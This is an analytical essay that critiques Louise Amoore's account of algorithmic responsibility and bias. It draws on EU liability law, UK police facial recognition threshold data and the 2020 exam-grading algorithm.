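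This seems plainly right as a point about blame, and it isn't clear that Amoore denies it. She told UNSW Centre for Ideas that one person's successful visa application has a close relationship, through the model, to another person's future refusal. One can accept that relationship, and even feel some solidarity because of it, without thinking the successful applicant did anything wrong. Coyne's example rules out reading "the attributes of ourselves and others" as a theory of shared guilt. It is harder to apply to a custody officer whose biased decisions became training data. The officer is to blame for those decisions, but not automatically for a later choice to automate them.

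### Whether partial accounts let people off

Emily Gilbert, a geographer at the University of Toronto, raises a more practical worry in the review forum, asking whether Amoore's focus on opacity and incompleteness keeps attention on the design of algorithms and so avoids holding their effects to account. Taking the military as a test case, Gilbert argues that telling an army its algorithms are partial and complex will not stop it from buying them. It may even be a selling point, since armies invest in these systems for the unexpected things they might do.

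Amoore replies that she takes this very seriously. She says algorithms can't be accountable in the sense of giving a transparent explanation of themselves, but people can demand partial accounts of the conditions that produced them. Such demands would "extend and multiply the possible sites" where ethical and political questions arise. She likewise told the UNSW Centre for Ideas that her approach should extend the places where we think about human responsibility and not reduce it. Her example in the forum is Amazon's moratorium on police use of its face recognition software. Amoore would ask which other forms of recognition spread unnoticed after the company's withdrawal, which most people would see as accountability.

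That question is useful, but it only partly answers Gilbert. A longer list of sites gives an investigator more places to look, but no rule for ranking them or deciding who has to pay, stop or resign. Without such a rule, adding sites could help a company that wants to blame everyone else. Amoore also says she doesn't treat the big technology companies as the primary place to seek accountability, which makes the gap more noticeable because they often have the most control over what a system does.

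Reviewers disagree about how much responsibility Amoore thinks individual humans can bear. Jeffery takes the book to mean that "there is no individual human who can be responsible" for a given algorithm's effects. *For cloud ethics*, a note that applies the book to Amazon's abandoned hiring software, similarly presents her as believing that responsibility for errors can't belong to a reasoning subject, human or algorithmic. McElroy attributes a weaker claim to her, that individual human authors are not the only ones responsible.

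McElroy takes Amoore to mean that nobody is solely responsible, while Jeffery takes her to mean that nobody is responsible at all. Jeffery's reading has some basis in the text. On page 66, in a passage that Coyne quotes, Amoore asks "who precisely is the figure of the human in the loop?" and plainly doesn't expect a name. But her replies since publication fit McElroy's reading, and so does the logic, because four people can each be responsible for one death. McElroy's reading is the better one, and it is less radical than the chapter sounds. *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (2017), a review of the engineering literature, already listed the surgeon, the hospital, the robot's designer and the insurer as parties who might be culpable for an error.

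### How EU law handles a composite

The EU revised its Product Liability Directive in 2024, and the new rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They treat software, including AI, as a product. A patient with a clipped bile duct would have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but not that anyone had been careless.

Several of the rules address the features Amoore finds most troublesome. A court deciding whether a product was defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm it causes. A manufacturer is normally not liable for a defect that probably appeared only after sale, unless it came from an update, or the lack of a necessary safety update, within the manufacturer's control.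 If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it unless the defendant proves otherwise. If several companies are liable for the same injury, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide the cost.

None of this requires a court to find one human author. Judges can accept that many parties produced the harm, work from an incomplete explanation and still order somebody to pay. The rule on dividing the cost also provides part of what is missing from Amoore's reply to Gilbert. It suggests that the law can handle composites better than *On Intuition* allows, at least when the claim is for money and the defendant is a manufacturer.

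The surgeon and the hospital are still subject to national negligence law. Nordqvist reports that a 2026 white paper by SAGES, an American society of surgeons, lists clinicians, healthcare systems and AI developers as parties who might share liability, and calls for clearer standards on testing, consent and monitoring. The directive would not apply at the UK hospital that McElroy mentions.

It would also do little for most of the people in Amoore's other examples. The directive compensates for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. Someone whom a border system wrongly marks as a risk, or whom the police pick out at a protest, has often suffered none of these. A separate directive on AI liability could have made some discrimination claims easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew its proposal in 2025. Such people have to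 rely on equality, data protection and administrative law.

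## Bias, error and the reduction to one output

Equality law can help people whom an algorithm treats worse because of their race or sex. Many campaigners and engineers also hope to remove bias from the algorithm itself, but Amoore thinks this is impossible. She writes that algorithms "categorically require bias and assumption to function in the world" (p. 74, quoted by Guha).

The idea came from her fieldwork with the borders and immigration team's data scientists. She told UNSW Centre for Ideas that while they were adjusting their model, she noticed that "bias" was a good word to them. They meant that the model weighted some signals more heavily than others, and that without this weighting it would have nothing useful to pass from one neuron to the next. She then traced this usage through computer science textbooks.

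### Technical bias and social bias

The technical point is correct. Suppose a system has three yes-or-no facts about each traveler and must label travelers "risk" or "no risk". The facts can combine in eight ways, so there are 256 possible rules for assigning the labels. Once the system has the right label for seven combinations, two rules still fit, one labeling the eighth "risk" and the other "no risk". The examples can't determine which rule is right, so the system needs an assumption, such as that similar travelers get similar labels. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made this argument in 1980 and called such assumptions bias.

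| | Technical bias | Social bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meaning | Assumptions and constant terms that a system needs to generalize from examples | Systematic unfair treatment of a group |
| Example | Similar travelers get similar labels | Black women get more false matches than White women |
| How to find it | Examine the design and the weights | Compare what happens to different groups |
| Can it be zero? | No | Sometimes, on a given measure |

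Amoore moves too quickly from the technical meaning to the social one. She told the UNSW Centre for Ideas that no algorithm could be completely fair or non-discriminatory, because it must always "discriminate between signals". But "discriminate" also has two meanings. AlexNet's edge filters discriminate between light and dark pixels, which is not unfair to anyone. The need to weight signals doesn't show that a system must treat any group unfairly.

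In the 2021 review forum, Straube lists "bias" among several technical terms whose double meanings Amoore exploits, and asks how much of this is writing style and how much is deliberate method. She replies that it is deliberate. The data scientists' usage had unsettled her own idea of bias, and she wants to ask about the dangers of assuming that an algorithm could be unbiased. Using double meanings is a good way to find questions but a poor way to prove anything, because a reader can accept the textbook meaning and come away believing the social one.

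Dwyer's version is more careful because he separates the bias that a network needs in its architecture from the bias in its training data. He takes Amoore to mean that adjusting the data will never wholly solve the problem. That claim is plausible. Guha points out that after Google fixed the sexualized results for "black girls" that Safiya Noble had criticized, searches for Asian girls and Latinas still returned sexualized results.

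### Error as a signal and as a harm

"Error" also has two meanings. In training, error is used to adjust the weights, as in the toy neuron. Guha takes Amoore to be saying that machine learning treats error as something it needs in order to work, and no longer as a problem.

A recognition error is still a problem for the person it happens to. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist in London, says that police detained him for 30 minutes while he proved his identity, after live facial recognition cameras wrongly matched his face. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that he is suing. Training minimizes the average error over many examples, and that average can be low even when the error rate is high for a few people.

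When developers test a system on the public, the same event can harm people and supply the training signal. Amoore told UNSW Centre for Ideas that networks learn best in volatile surroundings, which supply data unlike what they trained on. She cited Claudia Aradau's work on migrant camps in the Greek islands, where machine learning was in use even though there was hardly any sanitation or water. If such systems improve this way, the people harmed by the errors are not the ones who benefit from the corrections, and this is a stronger argument than the one about bias.

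The Associated Press reported in July 2015 that a robot at a Volkswagen plant grabbed a contractor and crushed him against a metal plate. There is no sign that a recognition error caused his death, so the case doesn't belong in this section.

### What a threshold decides

Invented numbers make Amoore's example of a face that scores 0.67 easier to assess. Suppose 100,000 people walk past a police camera and 20 of them are on a watchlist.

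| | Threshold 0.60 | Threshold 0.67 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Listed people found | 18 | 14 |
| Listed people missed | 2 | 6 |
| False alerts | 100 | 10 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 15% | 58% |

Raising the threshold spares 90 people a false alert but lets four more listed people walk past. The person choosing the threshold is unlikely to be one of the 90. Whether raising it is worthwhile depends on why those four are on the list. It might be worth stopping 90 strangers for a few minutes to find four people planning a bombing, but hardly to find four people with unpaid fines.

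The share of correct alerts depends on the software and on how many people in the crowd are on the list. If 200 of the 100,000 were on the list, the software would find 180 of them at the lower threshold and still raise about 100 false alerts, so about 64% of alerts would be correct.

Amoore could use the same numbers to make a better argument than the one about signals. Suppose 10 of the 20 listed people belong to a group that makes up 20,000 of the passers-by, and the other 10 to a group that makes up 80,000. At 0.60, the system finds nine of the listed people in each group and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, which is 20 people in the smaller group and 80 in the larger. The error rates are identical, but an alert is right 31% of the time in the smaller group and only 10% in the larger, so making alerts equally reliable would require unequal error rates.

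Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a general result of this kind in 2016. When groups differ in this way, an imperfect system can't be fair by every reasonable measure at once, so somebody has to choose one. This gives some support to Amoore's "no", but it doesn't excuse a system whose error rates differ a hundredfold.

### How British police set theirs

Real facial recognition systems in live use can do far better than the invented one. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts that the Metropolitan Police's cameras raised in 2024–25 were true, at a threshold of 0.6. These counts leave out people on the watchlist whom the cameras missed. A system can also raise few false alerts and still achieve little. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that rail police spent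 £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces, and that the technology produced one false match and led directly to no arrests.

Searches of stored pictures have a worse record. Police compare a still image, such as one from a security camera, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software they use, made by Cognitec, with pictures of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody photographs. In 3,914 of the searches, the person was not in the database, so any result above the threshold was false.

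| Threshold | True matches found | False matches, all searches | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

The standard error of the 0.04% figure is as large as the figure itself, so the exact ratio between groups is unreliable, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. The weights are the same in every row, and changing only the threshold lowers the false-match rate for Black women from 72% to zero.

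At 0.90, the software still didn't perform equally across groups. It found 98% of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91% of the White volunteers and 87% of the Black volunteers. A missed match may benefit a suspect, but police also use these searches to identify missing and dead people.

When police search stored pictures, a false match endangers someone in the database, usually from the same demographic group as the person in the still. The risk to each group therefore depends partly on whom the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory estimated that, at a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 37% of false top candidates if police searched for each group equally often, but 9% if searches were proportional to arrests. In the second case, Asian men would make up 27%, although they account for only about 7% of arrests. This fits Amoore's view that an outcome depends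 on the whole arrangement and not on the algorithm alone.

The way police chose their threshold fits it too. Wilding and Boffey report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and that the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold. It reversed the order a month later, after forces complained of fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. With pictures as clear as the laboratory's, most of the lost leads would have been false, since even at 0.90 the software found 92% of true matches. With blurred stills, the software would have missed more true matches, and the two percentages don't show how many of the lost leads were true.

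The Home Office (the UK's interior ministry) and the council refused to say what the threshold is now. The log *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* does list a threshold of 0.64 for cameras at the port of Holyhead, but scores from different algorithms aren't comparable.

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) gives a clue to the secret police setting. It puts the rate of true matches at that setting above 99%. In the laboratory's results, the rate is that high only at settings of about 0.80 or lower, where false matches are frequent and very unequal. The real database is also about 100 times the size of the test one, which creates more chances of a false match.

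The Home Office has since bought a different algorithm from Idemia. A second Home Office summary, published on the same day, reports that at some settings the algorithm is highly accurate, with no significant variation between demographic groups. Idemia's algorithm needs assumptions and weights just as Cognitec's does, so this is the most direct evidence against inferring social bias from technical bias.

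However, "no significant variation" here means variation that the laboratory judged too small to be statistically significant. At a setting of 0.85, Cognitec's software still had a false-match rate of 1.2% for Black women and zero for White people.

### The single output

Amoore's deeper objection would apply even to a perfectly even-handed system. On page 80, which Dwyer quotes in the review forum, she warns against reducing "the multiplicity of potential futures to a single output". The argument runs roughly as follows:

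1. A person's future is open, and includes things that no past data could contain.
2. An algorithm turns data about that person and others into one score, and an institution acts on it.
3. Acting on the score closes off some of those futures.
4. So an accurate score can still wrong someone.

Her best example is the algorithm that set school grades in the UK in 2020, when the pandemic prevented exams. She told UNSW Centre for Ideas that it was an old-fashioned set of rules, not machine learning. In England, teachers ranked the pupils in each subject, and the algorithm assigned grades in that order, based largely on the school's past results. In a class of 20 at a school where one pupil in 20 usually got an A, only the pupil ranked first could expect one.

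Pupils in very small classes, which are more common in private schools, kept the grades their teachers gave them. Amoore puts the cutoff at 20 pupils, but the full exemption applied to classes of up to about five, and a partial one to classes of up to 15. The algorithm lowered about 39% of teachers' A-level grades in England, and the government dropped it within four days of the results.

Amoore was struck that the teenagers who protested wanted the algorithm scrapped, not made fairer. She thinks they were defending their potential against calculation. The fourth step is somewhat persuasive, because many people would still feel that something had gone wrong even if the algorithm had given every pupil exactly the grade they would have earned in the exam.

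But an exam also reduces two years of work to a letter. An exam grade depends on the pupil's own answers, whereas the algorithm relied heavily on other people's results. The objection is to the use of that evidence and to the pupil's lack of any chance to change it, and has little to do with the number of outputs. The government replaced the algorithm's grades with the ones teachers had proposed, which were also a single letter per subject.

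The Home Office's visa-streaming tool is a less convincing case. It sorted applications into red, amber and green, partly by nationality, and officials then made the decisions. Foxglove, a legal campaign group, and the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants challenged it under the Equality Act 2010. Amoore writes that they got some of the input data removed, but they also got the Home Office to agree, in August 2020 and before the case reached a hearing, to stop using the tool and redesign it. Greater accuracy would not have answered their complaint, which is consistent with Amoore's argument. But accuracy is already an insufficient defense under discrimination law, which does not rely on any theory about closed futures.

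An official working from a paper file also reaches a yes or no decision. *For cloud ethics* interprets Amoore as saying that uncertainty runs through all decision-making, and if so, the reduction to one output can't be what sets algorithms apart. Scale is a better candidate, because one threshold can affect the roughly 25,000 searches that police run on the national database each month, whereas a prejudiced officer affects only their own cases.

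Some systems don't produce just one output. The Cognitec software returns a ranked list of candidates, up to 200 in the laboratory's tests, or an empty list if nobody scores above the threshold. Engineers can also let a system mark a case as uncertain. In the invented crowd, 94 people score between 0.60 and 0.67, and four of them are on the watchlist. The system could mark all 94 as uncertain and ask an officer to compare the pictures before anyone is stopped.

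That would prevent many pointless stops, but someone would still have to decide about each of the 94. Uncertain results can also be more common for some groups than for others. At 0.90, the Cognitec software failed to return the right person in 17% of searches for Black men and 1% of searches for Asian men.

Even when software returns a list of possibilities, people may not treat it as one. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian story, reports that some investigators didn't know that matches were intelligence and not evidence, and that some acted on possible matches without enough further checks. After the software had finished, these investigators made the reduction to one output that worries Amoore.

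### Remedies

In the review forum, Gilbert finds it "less clear" after reading Amoore how anyone can address racial and other biases. McElroy similarly complains that the book often reads as "a world apart" from the work of people who organize against these systems. McElroy's example is the tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn, who stopped their landlord from installing face recognition.

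Amoore told UNSW Centre for Ideas that she deliberately did not set out a political project. She described Foxglove's legal challenge as necessary but insufficient, because a model can still discriminate through other inputs after one is removed. That is true of the model, but British equality law also covers indirect discrimination, in which a neutral-looking criterion puts a group at an unjustified disadvantage.

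The police case supports "insufficient" in a different way. A technical remedy greatly reduced the bias, but it lasted only a month because police forces wanted more leads. The data protection regulator could hardly object, since it learned of the bias only in late 2025, according to ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). No outside body both knew about the threshold and could keep it in place. Amoore's approach helps to identify the threshold as a political decision, but Gilbert is right that it gives little guidance on who should control the threshold.

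In November 2026 the government announced new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog for police use of facial recognition (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026). To prevent a repeat of 2024, the watchdog would need to see the thresholds police forces use and be able to overrule them.
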